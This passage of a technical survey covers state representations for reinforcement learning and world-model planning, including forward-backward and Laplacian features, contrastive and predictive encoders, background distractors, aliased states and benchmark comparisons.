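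Some aims also fall outside "every reward". Bagatella and colleagues point out that the policies may all be deterministic, which is enough for ordinary rewards but not for a task such as using two actions equally often. Their version adds a bonus for random behaviour during training so that it also learns stochastic policies.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, question whether the two conditions can hold in practice. Their first objection is that an exact solution needs at least as many coordinates as there are state-action pairs, because the successor matrix always has an inverse (I − γP, up to a constant factor). In a continuous world, it needs infinitely many.

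Shortening the embedding can remove information needed to predict values. Suppose the two-way walker on the ring receives a reward of 1 at A and C and −1 at B and D. This reward is the alternating eigenvector of the successor matrix, with eigenvalue 1, so the values are also 1 and −1. An embedding with only the three leading coordinates predicts a value of 0 everywhere. Zheng and colleagues prove that for some rewards the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying this reward by 100 also multiplies the error by 100, so their result does not show how large the error is for a typical task. The error should be much smaller for rewards that vary gradually along transitions.

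The second objection is that the conditions are circular, because the policy depends on F and F has to describe the future under that policy. For a fixed policy, each application of the Bellman equation brings any two estimates closer together by a factor of γ, so repeated updates converge to one answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that this argument fails when the policy changes along with F. Training then lacks the usual guarantee of convergence, though they don't prove that it cannot converge.

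They then trained the method in a world with three states. In the first state, three actions lead to the three states, including itself, and the other two states can never be left. After 100,000 updates with exact successor measures, the error in the predicted visit ratios was still about 0.04. The predicted values also changed in the wrong way when the reward was rescaled or shifted by a constant, although neither change affects which policy is best. A version that described one fixed policy reduced all its errors to about 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 updates. That version had an easier target, so the comparison supports the diagnosis of circularity but does not show which method gives better behaviour.

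Forward-backward training also proved difficult in earlier experiments. In *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024), its success rate on a simulated robot arm rose and then fell during training. Lawson and colleagues obtained an average of 17% with it in five of their environments, compared with 31% for cloning with the temporal-difference loss, though the two methods also choose actions differently.

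Zheng and colleagues propose describing only the behaviour policy and then improving on it once. At each state, their agent picks the action that would be best if it followed the recorded behaviour from then on. This method outperformed the original in eight of ten benchmark domains, but it again depends on the recordings.

In a simple example, a recorded walker moves around a ring of eight states, nearly always clockwise, with just enough exceptions to show where the other action leads. If the goal is one place anticlockwise, the agent goes straight there. If the goal is three places anticlockwise, one step in that direction followed by the recorded behaviour takes about 7 steps, while going clockwise from the start takes 5, so the agent goes the long way round. Each further round of improvement would let the agent take the short route to goals one place farther away. Zheng and colleagues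 acknowledge that their policies can be suboptimal when a task needs several rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the circularity by separating what the world determines from what the policy determines. For any policy, the discounted visits to a state equal the visits at the start plus γ times the visits that flow in from other states and actions. This equation is linear and doesn't mention the policy, which only decides how the visits to each state divide among the actions. Every solution is therefore a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors, and only the weights depend on the policy:

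M_π = b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The ring with three actions has 12 state-action pairs and four such equations, so eight weights describe the visits from a given start. Given a reward, the program searches for the weights that give the highest return without making any number of visits negative. In a large world the basis has to be approximate, and Agarwal and colleagues say it is unclear how large the basis should be.

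The network learns the basis from many sampled policies, each of which assigns every state a random action from those the data support. Such policies seldom travel far. In a corridor where each cell is assigned left or right with equal probability, a sampled policy carries the walker ten cells to the right only if all ten cells point right, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the walker gets stuck between two cells that point at each other. The basis can still describe a purposeful walk, but the network has to learn it mostly from policies that don't produce one.

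In two small gridworlds, the policies that Agarwal and colleagues inferred contained fewer wrong actions than those from forward-backward representations or Laplacian eigenvectors. They collected the data by starting the agent in random cells and choosing its actions at random, so the data covered every transition. They leave the effect of poorer coverage to future work.

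## Partial views and features that stay constant within a trajectory

Most of the theory so far assumes that the encoder receives the state itself. A camera image, however, includes details that have nothing to do with the agent's movements, such as the wallpaper, and omits details that matter, such as what is inside a closed drawer.

### Telling trajectories apart by background

Suppose someone records the two-way walker on the ring in 1,000 rooms, one trajectory per room, and every room has its own wallpaper. A contrastive learner takes 512 pairs of successive images, each from a different room, and has to find each image's partner among the 512 candidates. The wallpaper alone is enough to match every pair. It brings the InfoNCE loss from 6.24, the value for guessing, to almost zero, and adding the walker's position to the embedding can't lower it further. An encoder that recorded only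 the position would reach a loss of 5.89. An encoder can therefore minimize the loss without learning which positions follow one another.

The squared contrastive loss has the same problem, even though its negatives can come from the same room. The walker never changes rooms, so the chain splits into 1,000 separate parts and has 1,000 independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, each constant within every room. The coordinates of the square have eigenvalue 1/2. An embedding with at most 1,000 dimensions therefore minimizes the loss by using all of them for the wallpaper.

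In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko and colleagues found this failure in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze whose walls differ between levels. Ordinary temporal contrastive learning almost immediately reached nearly 100% accuracy at recognising true pairs, but distances between its embeddings correlated poorly with the number of moves between states. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, each maze formed a small, isolated cluster.

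They write each state as (c, fᵢ), where the context c stays constant throughout the trajectory and the temporal part fᵢ changes. In Sokoban, c is the layout of walls and targets, and fᵢ is the position of the player and boxes. Their remedy is to draw the negatives from trajectories with the same context, so that the context can't distinguish a true partner from a false one. Training then maximises a lower bound on the conditional mutual information I(X; X⁺ | C), which measures how much a state X reveals about its partner X⁺ to someone who already knows the context. By the chain rule,

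I(X; X⁺ | C) = I(X; X⁺) + I(X⁺; C | X) − I(X⁺; C)

The middle term is zero if X already shows the whole context, as every Sokoban frame does. In the wallpaper example, a state contains 7.25 units of information about its successor, of which 6.91 concern the wallpaper. Subtracting these leaves 0.35 units (calculated before rounding), which come from the walker's position.

In practice the learner doesn't know which parts of an image are context, so Ziarko and colleagues let each trajectory supply more than one pair to a batch. With two pairs per trajectory, one of the 511 negatives for each image comes from its own trajectory. The wallpaper now narrows the choice to two candidates, which leaves a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and only the position can reduce it further. The loss therefore rewards learning about time, but it also still rewards encoding the background, because the wallpaper rules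 out the other 510 candidates.

If all negatives came from the same trajectory, features that stay constant within it would not help the encoder tell positives from negatives, but Ziarko and colleagues report that this made performance worse. This may be because nothing then relates the embeddings of different trajectories to each other. The context can also be useful, since the walls determine how many moves separate two positions. An encoder trained with same-context negatives can still use the walls to estimate that number.

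| Test | Ordinary contrastive | With same-trajectory negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube, share solved by a limited search | 54% | 63% |
| Rubik's Cube, average moves without search | 1,830 | 449 |
| 15-puzzle, average moves without search | 120 | 82 |
| Simulated robot hand, correlation of distance with time | 0.5 to 0.8 | above 0.9 |

Success with search improved most in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles whose layout stays fixed within a trajectory. The Rubik's Cube has no fixed context, but each turn leaves many stickers where they were. For well-shuffled cubes, counting matching stickers is enough to recognise true pairs with 90% accuracy, so a slowly changing context can provide the same shortcut. Sokoban remained difficult without search, probably because of dead ends such as a box stuck in a corner.

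### When matching similarities removes irrelevant details

SpecWM's temporal loss compares frames only within a clip, so it never rewards an encoder for telling clips apart. Molin and colleagues also prove that their general similarity loss can remove irrelevant details. They divide each observation into a relevant part, which affects the target similarities, and a nuisance part, which does not. If the expected loss is zero and the nuisance part varies enough, changing only that part leaves the embedding unchanged.

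A nuisance feature varies enough within trajectories if, whenever one value can occur at one state and another value at a second state, a single trajectory can visit both states with those values. The combination may be rare. Independent camera noise meets this condition, and rain or moving leaves can too.

The proof is short. Take a clip of three frames with embeddings b₁, b₂ and b₃, scaled to the lengths that the target prescribes.

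1. Zero loss means that the inner product of every pair equals its target.
2. This remains true if we redraw each frame's nuisance independently. Otherwise the combinations that break the equality would sometimes occur in the recordings, and the expected loss would be above zero.
3. The target is centred, so its nine entries add up to zero. Their sum is also the squared length of b₁ + b₂ + b₃, so the three vectors add up to zero.
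4. Now redraw the nuisance in the first frame only. The sum is still zero and b₂ and b₃ are the same as before, so b₁ must be the same too.

The second step fails when the background stays constant within a clip. If half the rooms are red and half are blue, a red first frame and a blue second frame are each possible, but never in the same clip. The loss therefore doesn't constrain how the embedding of a red image relates to that of a blue one.

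For example, an encoder could place the ring's states at the corners of the usual square in red rooms and turn the square by 180 degrees in blue rooms. Rotating all of a clip's vectors together doesn't change its loss, but A in a blue room has the same vector as C in a red room. A linear probe fitted to both kinds of room would explain none of the variance in the walker's position, although a probe fitted to either kind alone would work perfectly.

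The background can also enter the embeddings as a vector shared by all frames of a clip, because centring removes anything the frames share. If embeddings of length 1 matched SpecWM's centred target for a 23-frame clip exactly, this shared vector would make up about 43% of their squared length. The similarity loss would be the same whether the vector was identical for every clip or different for every wallpaper. A vector that varies with the wallpaper would harm a planner only if its goal image came from a different room.

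Training within clips thus no longer rewards the network for encoding the background, but doesn't penalize it for doing so either. The network may still discard the background. When Molin and colleagues computed the within-clip targets from the robot's joint readings instead of from time, a linear probe recovered the arm's position with an R² of 0.69 but the drawer's with an R² of 0.01.

We can conclude less from the theorem about the temporal target, because SpecWM's temporal version leaves out the scaling that the proof uses, and its loss usually can't reach zero. When the walker waits at A, two identical images have different targets, and one vector can't match both. "Relevant" also has an odd meaning here, because the target depends only on time. If a clock hangs on the wall, an encoder with enough coordinates could match every target by encoding only the clock and nothing about the robot.

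### Why predictive embeddings favour slow features

Learning by prediction creates a similar problem. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder and a predictor together so that the predicted embedding of the next observation matches the actual one, usually with an added loss term that prevents collapse. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on a million short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The embeddings contained the dot's position when the noise changed at every frame, but not when each video had its own fixed noise, even after separate tuning for each noise level.

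The training objective has a trivial solution in which the encoder copies some of the background's values into the embedding and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The prediction error is zero because the background doesn't change within a video. The embeddings still vary from video to video, so this solution also satisfies the terms that prevent collapse.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) prove in *H-JEPA* that no regulariser that depends only on the distribution of single embeddings can exclude this solution. If backgrounds vary continuously between episodes, an encoder can convert the background into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then into a vector with any distribution the regulariser requires. This construction fails if every episode has the same background, because the embedding would be constant everywhere. This explains why such models can work in simulators with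 a fixed scene.

In trained models, variation between episodes made up 75% of the variance of the embeddings on DROID, a collection of real robot videos with changing scenes, but only 28% in a simulated cube task. On DROID, the model's plans became worse than leaving the arm still unless training included an inverse-dynamics loss. This loss requires the model to recover the action from two successive embeddings, which is impossible if they contain only the background.

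But an inverse-dynamics loss needs recorded actions and encourages the encoder to keep only what those actions affect. In a three-dot version of the dot experiment, it preserved the position of the dot the agent controlled, with an error of 0.035. Its error for a stationary dot was 0.272, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding embeddings for changing over time, which needs no actions. This stopped the predictor from just copying its input, but the plans were still no better than not moving.

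The problem also affects more recent models. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (Bui, Pippos and Dayoub, 2026) added fixed noise to each episode of a simulated robot task, and LeWorldModel failed to learn any of the dynamics. *MotionJEPA* (2026) found that a static wood texture in the background substantially reduced the same model's planning success. Training on the difference between images helped, as did an inverse-dynamics loss.

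Moving distractors can also mislead temporal contrastive learning. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) give the example of geese walking behind an agent. The geese's movements are as predictable over time as the agent's, so temporal contrastive learning can reach its lowest loss by tracking the geese alone. Misra, Saran and colleagues prove that, with such distractors, learning from video without actions can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions. They also prove that temporal contrastive learning works when the only noise is independent.

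Slowness is only part of the explanation. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue that a JEPA selects features as a set, favouring the set whose present values give the most information about its own next values. In the wallpaper example, the present wallpaper removes all uncertainty about the next one, while the present position on the ring removes only a quarter of the uncertainty about the next position. If space in the embedding is limited, it is better used to encode the wallpaper. However, a JEPA can still encode an unpredictable traffic light if the light helps to predict when a cyclist will move. In their experiments with artificial images, such a feature became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting others.

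Slow features can also be the useful ones. In many tabletop tasks, the arm moves constantly, while a cube or drawer moves only when the arm moves it. Bui and colleagues applied slow feature analysis to the embeddings of trained world models and kept the 42 slowest directions. In one model, a linear probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.95 with the cube's true position, but only 0.47 with the gripper's.

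Bui and colleagues then had policies propose eight candidate action sequences and chose the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal. Using distances in the slow directions raised the success rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points across 15 combinations of policy and task, compared with 1.3 points for distances in the full embeddings. They trained each model only once, but the success rate rose in 14 of the 15 combinations and fell in none. They expect the advantage to disappear where other things move by themselves or the lighting drifts.

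### Objects that rarely move

An object that moves too rarely causes the opposite problem for training within clips. In CALVIN, blocks move only when the robot handles them. If a block moves on average once every 1,000 sampled frames, it moves in only about 2% of 23-frame clips. In the other clips its position is constant, so the similarity loss doesn't train the encoder to record it.

This is why Molin and colleagues give CALVIN clips the distant frames and second, long-range kernel described earlier. The added frames lie roughly 20 seconds to 3 minutes from the clip, count only towards the similarity loss and need no recorded actions. With the short-range kernel alone, the targets before centring would be 0.014 for a gap of 300 simulator frames and less than 0.000001 for a gap of 1,000, both practically zero. Averaging the two kernels gives 0.26 and 0.05, so the targets still differ between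 a gap of 20 seconds and one of a minute.

Suppose the arm has the same posture in two frames a minute apart, but has moved a block into a drawer in between. An encoder that records only the posture gives both frames the same vector, although their target similarity is low. Recording the block's position reduces the error, but so does recording anything else that changes over a few minutes, such as the angle of the sunlight. The training objective doesn't constrain how the encoder represents a background that stays the same for the whole recording. Molin and colleagues' ablations don't test the distant frames separately, so it isn't clear how much those frames contribute.

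### States that look alike

The theory also assumes that different states never produce the same observation, a condition that Misra, Saran and colleagues call disjoint emission. States that do share an observation are aliased. The encoder gives them the same vector, and training fits that vector to an average.

Suppose A and B on the ring are both plain white, while C and D look different from everything else. With γ = 0.8, the expected discounted number of visits from A is 2/3 to C and 1 to D. From B, it is 1 to C and 2/3 to D. The embedding of "white" averages these to 5/6 for each, so it no longer shows whether C or D is nearby.

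The same holds for SpecWM's temporal target in long trajectories. The first step of the earlier proof, which replaces a varying target with its average, works for observations as well as states. Summing the later steps over the hidden states shows that the target for two observations is the average of the targets for the states behind them, weighted by each state's share of the time. T times the target approaches 16/3 for A and C and 8 for B and C, so for "white" and C it approaches their average, 20/3.

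Temporal-difference learning spreads the error to other states. A walker that goes from D to "white" must be at A, but the learner uses its estimate for "white", as if the walker might be at B. It therefore estimates 1.04 visits to C from D instead of 1, although D itself is not aliased.

Remembering earlier observations can restore the distinction. If the walker was at D one step ago and now sees white, it must be at A. After a second white image in a row, the walker may have moved to B, so the probability of A falls to 2/3. After a third, it is 5/9. The memory becomes less informative the longer the walker sees only white. These probabilities, updated after every observation, form a Markov state, so the theory would apply again to an encoder that received them.

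SpecWM's predictor receives the last three sampled observations, so it can use recent movement to forecast the next embedding, but its encoder still gives identical images the same vector. A single goal image also can't show which of several identical-looking states the agent should reach.

A longer memory would help the encoder, but it could also bring back the clock problem. An encoder that can count the frames since the start of a clip could match the temporal targets without using the images. A short, fixed window prevents this, but a window of three frames won't show which hotel floor a robot is on if it left the lift ten frames ago.

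## Measured usefulness for values, probes and planning

A trained embedding falls short of the ideal because it has few coordinates, limited training data and often a second training loss. How much this matters depends on whether an agent uses the embedding to estimate values, recover physical quantities or choose actions.

### The error in approximate values

Giorgi and colleagues bound the error of an agent that approximates values by a weighted sum of k learned coordinates. In their undiscounted setting, the value of a state is the expected total by which future rewards exceed their long-run average. The values satisfy v = r̄ + Pv, where r̄ is the reward minus that average, and adding the same constant to every value makes their average zero.

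Let ‖f‖ be the root mean square of f under the stationary distribution, and number the Laplacian eigenvalues upwards from λ₁ = 0. The best weighted sum v̂ then satisfies

‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖/√(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖√(2ε/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ))

where λₖ₊₁ is the first dropped eigenvalue and ε is the amount by which the trained coordinates miss the smallest possible graph-drawing loss.

The first term remains even if training finds the exact eigenvectors. Its derivation takes three steps and uses ⟨f, g⟩ to denote the average of fg under the stationary distribution.

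1. Multiplying v − Pv = r̄ by v and averaging gives ⟨v, Lv⟩ = ⟨v, r̄⟩, which is at most ‖v‖‖r̄‖.
2. Since v averages zero, ⟨v, Lv⟩ is at least λ₂‖v‖². Hence ‖v‖ is at most ‖r̄‖/λ₂, and ⟨v, Lv⟩ is at most ‖r̄‖²/λ₂.
3. The part of v that lies along the dropped eigenvectors adds at least λₖ₊₁ times its squared size to ⟨v, Lv⟩. Its squared size is therefore at most ‖r̄‖²/(λ₂λₖ₊₁).

Poorly connected graphs have a small λ₂, so the bound grows as connectivity falls. In the earlier example of two halls, the walker changes halls with probability 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2. If every position in one hall gives a reward of 1 and every position in the other gives −1, the values are 5 and −5. Lowering the probability of changing halls to 0.01 lowers λ₂ to 0.02 and changes the values to 50 and −50, because the walker stays much longer in its starting hall.

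However, these large values are exact multiples of the lowest non-constant eigenvector, so an embedding that keeps this eigenvector represents them without error. In any reversible chain, the component of v along an eigenvector equals the component of r̄ divided by the eigenvalue, so the first term of the bound improves to ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁, which doesn't depend on λ₂. Connectivity matters more when transitions run mostly one way, because part of a large value can then lie in the coordinates that the embedding drops.

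The second term of the bound covers error from imperfect training. Suppose we keep the constant and one other coordinate for the five-state corridor, whose next two eigenvalues are 0.10 and 0.35. If training misses the minimum by 0.01, the bound allows an extra error of 28% of ‖v‖. If the gap between the two eigenvalues were 0.025 instead of 0.25, the bound would allow 89% for the same shortfall, because the learned coordinate could contain much more of the wrong eigenvector. On the ring, the two eigenvalues are equal, so the term is infinite. Training may then produce either axis of the square, and perhaps only one of them suits the reward.

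Giorgi and colleagues tested how connectivity affects value approximation in a 15-by-15 grid with a goal in one corner. The agent moved at random, received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, and restarted in a random cell after reaching the goal. They removed between 1 and 50 connections between cells while keeping the grid in one piece, and approximated the values with a weighted sum of 20 coordinates. They calculated the weights exactly, so all the error was due to the coordinates. Over five random seeds, the error rose as they removed more connections, both with exact eigenvectors and with learned ones. It fell as they used more exact eigenvectors.

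The experiment is consistent with the bound but can't show that λ₂ caused the increase. Removing a connection from such a grid never raises any Laplacian eigenvalue, so the walls can lower λ₂₁, the first omitted eigenvalue, as well as λ₂. In an open grid without restarts, λ₂ is about 0.011 and λ₂₁ about 0.21. The general bound then allows an error of 21‖r̄‖, while the bound for reversible chains, which doesn't depend on λ₂, allows only 4.8‖r̄‖. The walk in the experiment is reversible except for the restarts, so the decrease in λ₂₁ may explain much of the increase.

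### Rewards outside the span

An agent can also use the coordinates to approximate the reward instead of the values. Before it knows any task, it learns a good policy for every reward of the form w·h(x), where w is a list of weights. When given a task, it finds w by linear regression of the reward on the coordinates, then follows the matching policy. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent needs no further training or planning.

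The policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the coordinates, which means that it lies in their linear span. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, bound the loss when it doesn't. If v* contains the optimal values for the true reward and vₖ* those for the reward fitted with k eigenvectors, then at every state

|v* − vₖ*| ≤ ‖r‖_G/((1 − γ)√λₖ₊₁)

where ‖r‖_G² is half the sum of P(x, y)(r(x) − r(y))² over all pairs of states. Rewards that change little from one step to the next have a small ‖r‖_G and need few eigenvectors.

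The bound is too loose to be informative when the goal is a single cell. A reward of 1 in one interior cell of the open 15-by-15 grid has ‖r‖_G = 1. With 20 eigenvectors, the bound is about 2.2/(1 − γ), more than twice the highest value any policy could achieve.

A poor fit to the reward can still lead to the right behaviour. Touati and colleagues consider an agent that can move either way around a ring of states. Two features, the cosine and sine of its position, are enough for it to reach any goal optimally. With 400 states, these features fit a reward of 1 at the goal with a wave only 0.005 high, but the wave peaks at the goal and falls away on both sides, so the agent takes the shorter way round.

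With a penalty of −1 on the state next to the goal, the two waves almost cancel. The remainder peaks about 100 states from the goal, a quarter of the way around the ring. If the agent is allowed to stay in place, it goes to that peak and stays there, although the optimal choice is still to go to the goal. More coordinates would bring the peak closer to the goal, but any short list of smooth coordinates poorly approximates a reward that changes sharply between neighbouring states.

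Chandrasekar and Machado show a similar failure in a gridworld with four rooms, where the policy for a reward fitted with five eigenvectors never reaches the goal. They go beyond the span of the eigenvectors by changing the weights w during the task. A second policy, trained on the new task, selects w based on the current state, and the agent follows the corresponding behaviour for a fixed number of steps before the next selection. In the four rooms, three behaviours of six steps each took the agent to the goal by a nearly optimal route.

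They also tested the method on three simulated robots: a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, with four tasks each. The second policy learned from 200,000 environment steps and chose new weights every five steps. The table gives the average change in score relative to the zero-shot policy, over 30 runs on one of three datasets.

| Coordinates | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker |
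|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +219% | −8% | +393% |
| 10 | +15% | +3% | +447% |
| 50 | 0% | +26% | +72% |

The gains are largest where the zero-shot policy is weak, which inflates the percentages. With few coordinates, switching helps the quadruped little because one coordinate, related to torso height, already captures most of what its tasks require. With 50 coordinates, switching made the cheetah 20% worse at walking backwards. The second policy could do as well as the zero-shot policy by choosing the zero-shot weights every time, but it doesn't always find them.

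Switching also requires far more experience of the task than the zero-shot policy, which needs 10,000 reward samples. It is therefore fairer to compare the switching agent with one that learns each task from scratch. Over the same 200,000 steps with ten coordinates, the switching agent accumulated 1.3 times as much reward as the agent learning from scratch for the cheetah, 2.9 times for the quadruped and 2.1 times for the walker.

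### Zero-shot benchmarks since 2023

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of features for zero-shot reinforcement learning. They tested forward-backward representations and ten ways of learning features on 13 tasks in four environments, the same three robots plus a maze. Each method learned from three datasets that different exploration algorithms collected, with ten random seeds. They compared each method with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on the same dataset with the task's rewards. On average, forward-backward representations reached 81% of that agent's score and Laplacian features reached 74%. No other method did consistently well.

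Contrastive features were the least predictable of the three. The table gives scores for two of the tasks. Each dataset is named after the algorithm that collected it.

| Task and dataset | Contrastive | Laplacian | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, APS | 12 | 432 | 410 |
| Maze, Proto | 19 | 571 | 326 |
| Maze, RND | 736 | 707 | 710 |
| Walker walking, APS | 76 | 386 | 817 |
| Walker walking, Proto | 92 | 883 | 917 |
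| Walker walking, RND | 53 | 748 | 760 |

In theory, contrastive learning with discounted gaps and Laplacian learning are closely related, so these differences are surprising. Part of the reason may be that the contrastive method used a discount of 0.6 for the robots and 0.2 for the maze, so most of its positive pairs were only one or two steps apart. Touati and colleagues also point out that sampling pairs along trajectories can give noisy estimates. A version that learned the same kind of factorisation from single transitions did much better on the walker, scoring 671 to 867 for walking, but scored only 145 and 134 in the maze on the first two datasets.

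By 2026, it was less clear which of the two leading methods, forward-backward representations and Laplacian features, performed better. Chandrasekar and Machado compared them again with 50 coordinates and found no significant difference overall. On the APS dataset, forward-backward representations averaged 622 for the cheetah, 612 for the quadruped and 484 for the walker, while Laplacian features averaged 591, 597 and 588. In the 2023 walker scores, on a dataset from the same exploration algorithm, forward-backward representations did better, averaging 600 against 506 for Laplacian features. Implementation details can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

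Adding coordinates stopped helping somewhere between 20 and 50, although agents trained on a single task still scored much higher. A longer list of features also makes the policies harder to learn, so the gap is probably not due only to the span of the features.

*TD-JEPA* (2025) learns features by combining self-prediction with temporal-difference learning, so its predictor estimates the discounted total of future features under each policy. The policy for weights z comes directly from the predictor and takes the action whose predicted features have the largest inner product with z. Prediction in the embedding is the main training objective, whereas many earlier methods used it only as an extra loss. The guarantee still covers only rewards in the span of the learned features, and the agent still finds z by linear regression.

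### What probes recover

The maze in the 2023 benchmark also shows that an embedding can work perfectly for a linear probe and still serve a zero-shot agent poorly. The agent received its position as two numbers, x and y. Features that kept these numbers would let a probe recover the position exactly, and the training objectives of several methods did not reward learning anything more. Those methods scored at most 27 in the maze. A weighted sum ax + by is always highest at the edge of a region, so no choice of weights can describe a goal in the middle of a room. Touati and colleagues conclude that a reasonable description of the state isn't enough for these agents, which need specific features.

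The probe is a harder test with images because the encoder first has to detect the objects. Molin and colleagues probed SpecWM in Scene, a simulated environment from the OGBench benchmark with a robot arm, a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons. They took 5,000 frames from recordings not used to train the encoder, fitted a regularised linear regression on 80% of those recordings and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with five different splits.

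The comparison covered several targets for the similarity loss, including time gaps and distances between the simulator's state records, which contain every object's position. The table shows R².

| | Time gaps | Learned quasimetric | State, within clips | State, all pairs | Depth image, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Arm | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
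| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Window | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Buttons | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Time gaps did almost as well on average as true state distances when both were used only within clips, and much better for the cube. This may be because the cube's position contributes too little to the total state distance within a short clip. With targets for all pairs, training also raised the weaker eigenvalues of the target relative to the stronger ones, which may be why the cube's score rose to 0.96. The comparison between 0.84 and 0.93 therefore doesn't measure only the loss from replacing state distances with time.

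The temporal result can't be due to action prediction alone. The earlier test used the same kind of predictor with joint readings as the target, yet probes recovered almost nothing about the objects. The comparison is imperfect because that target penalises an embedding that changes when a drawer opens, but it shows that the choice of target can matter more than the predictor.

Probe scores predicted planning performance poorly. SpecWM planned better than LeWorldModel in every environment, but probes didn't always recover the manipulated object's position more accurately from SpecWM's embedding. A probe can recover a block's position accurately even if that position takes up only a small part of the embedding, like the shrunken coordinate of the square in the first section. In that case, a plan that moves the block to the right place may score hardly better than one that doesn't move it.

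### SpecWM against LeWorldModel

The planning test used Scene and the simpler Cube environment from the same benchmark, along with CALVIN, a tabletop environment with several blocks and movable fixtures. Molin and colleagues gave both models the same 100 tasks in each environment. In each of 30 rounds, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. It carried out three fifths of the final plan before planning again.

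| | LeWorldModel | SpecWM with time gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Success in Cube | 52% | 68% |
| Success in Scene | 49% | 77% |
| Success in CALVIN | 29% | 51% |
| Clips per update | 138 of 4 frames | 24 of 23 frames |
| Images per update | 552 | 552 (744 in CALVIN) |
| Protection against collapse | Gaussian distribution | Similarity target |
| Prediction loss | Squared distance | Cosine |

Each success rate is an average over three training runs and three saved versions of each model. With only 100 tasks, the choice of tasks gives a rate of 68% a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. The advantage is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the models faced the same tasks and the differences range from 16 to 28 points.

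The planning tests used only nearby goals. The goal was 25 simulator steps ahead in Cube and Scene and 50 in CALVIN, which is five sampled frames in each case. The planning horizon equalled the distance to the goal in all three. Two frames this far apart have a short-range target similarity of exp(−5/7), or 0.49, before centring. The results therefore show that the embedding can guide an arm through one short movement, but not whether its similarities remain useful over hundreds of steps.

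Molin and colleagues added noisy copies of the recordings to the training data. For each recording, they restarted the simulator, repeated the recorded actions up to a random point and then added noise to the rest. This roughly doubled the data, to 2 million frames each for Cube and Scene and 3.6 million for CALVIN. A predictor trained only on competent behaviour may be inaccurate when the arm misses a block, and a planner that tries random actions has to predict many such mistakes.

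Both models planned worse without the spoiled recordings, but SpecWM kept its lead in all three environments, though this check used only one training run per model. Scoring plans by straight-line distance instead of cosine, or changing the normalisation layer, made little difference to either model, so neither choice explains the lead. The normalisation check also used only one run.

SpecWM got similar results with the learned quasimetric as its target, but these may understate what shortest-path distances could contribute. The quasimetric came from a separate network trained on the same images for only 9,500 updates, with a tolerance of ε = 0.25 for violating the one-step limit. In the earlier ring example, a tolerance of 0.11 was enough for such a network to miss a rarely used shortcut.

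The encoders and predictors have almost the same architecture and receive the same number of updates, so the comparison separates the effect of SpecWM's training method from that of the network design. It doesn't show how much of that effect comes from temporal similarity, because SpecWM also trains on longer clips, measures prediction error differently and, in CALVIN, trains on more images. Training LeWorldModel on clips of 23 frames would help to separate these effects.

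Action prediction also shapes the encoder in both models, which makes the results harder to interpret. In one ablation, Molin and colleagues stopped the prediction loss from changing the embedding of the next frame. Planning generally got worse, while probe results improved for some objects and declined for others. Part of SpecWM's success therefore comes from making future embeddings easier to predict. The loss still changed the encoder through the current frame, so the experiment doesn't show how well temporal similarity would work by itself.

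### Planning with Laplacian coordinates

A score for short plans is not enough to reach distant goals. Shehmar and colleagues plan at two levels using the scaled Laplacian embedding, whose squared distances approximate commute times. Their method, ALPS, groups the recorded states into clusters and connects two clusters when the recordings contain transitions between them. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route through the clusters, and a short-range planner then searches for actions that bring the agent closer to the centre of the next cluster.

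The first experiment compared ALPS with PcLast, an earlier planner that works the same way but learns its embedding by contrastive learning. To isolate the effect of the embeddings, the experiment removed the other main difference, a policy that suggests actions to the short-range planner. The agent was a point in a small maze, and the data were 500,000 random moves recorded as images. The table shows success rates averaged over ten seeds.

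| Maze | PcLast, no subgoals | ALPS, no subgoals | PcLast, 16 clusters | ALPS, 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 51% | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| Rooms | 30% | 92% | 57% | 96% |
| Spiral | 35% | 91% | 60% | 94% |

The results without subgoals are direct evidence that scaled Laplacian distance can guide an agent around walls. Earlier experiments with reward shaping gave the same result in other mazes.

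The full method includes the action-suggesting policy, which learns by imitating the recordings. Shehmar and colleagues compared it on OGBench with six methods that learn policies or values without a model of the environment. The table gives the best result among the six for each task.

| Task | Best earlier method | ALPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 2% | 92% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 3% | 62% |
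| Ant, large maze, noisy recordings | 10% | 90% |
| Point, maze with teleporters, short recordings | 44% | 13% |
| One cube | 68% | 68% |
| Two cubes | 40% | 2% |
| Scene | 51% | 26% |

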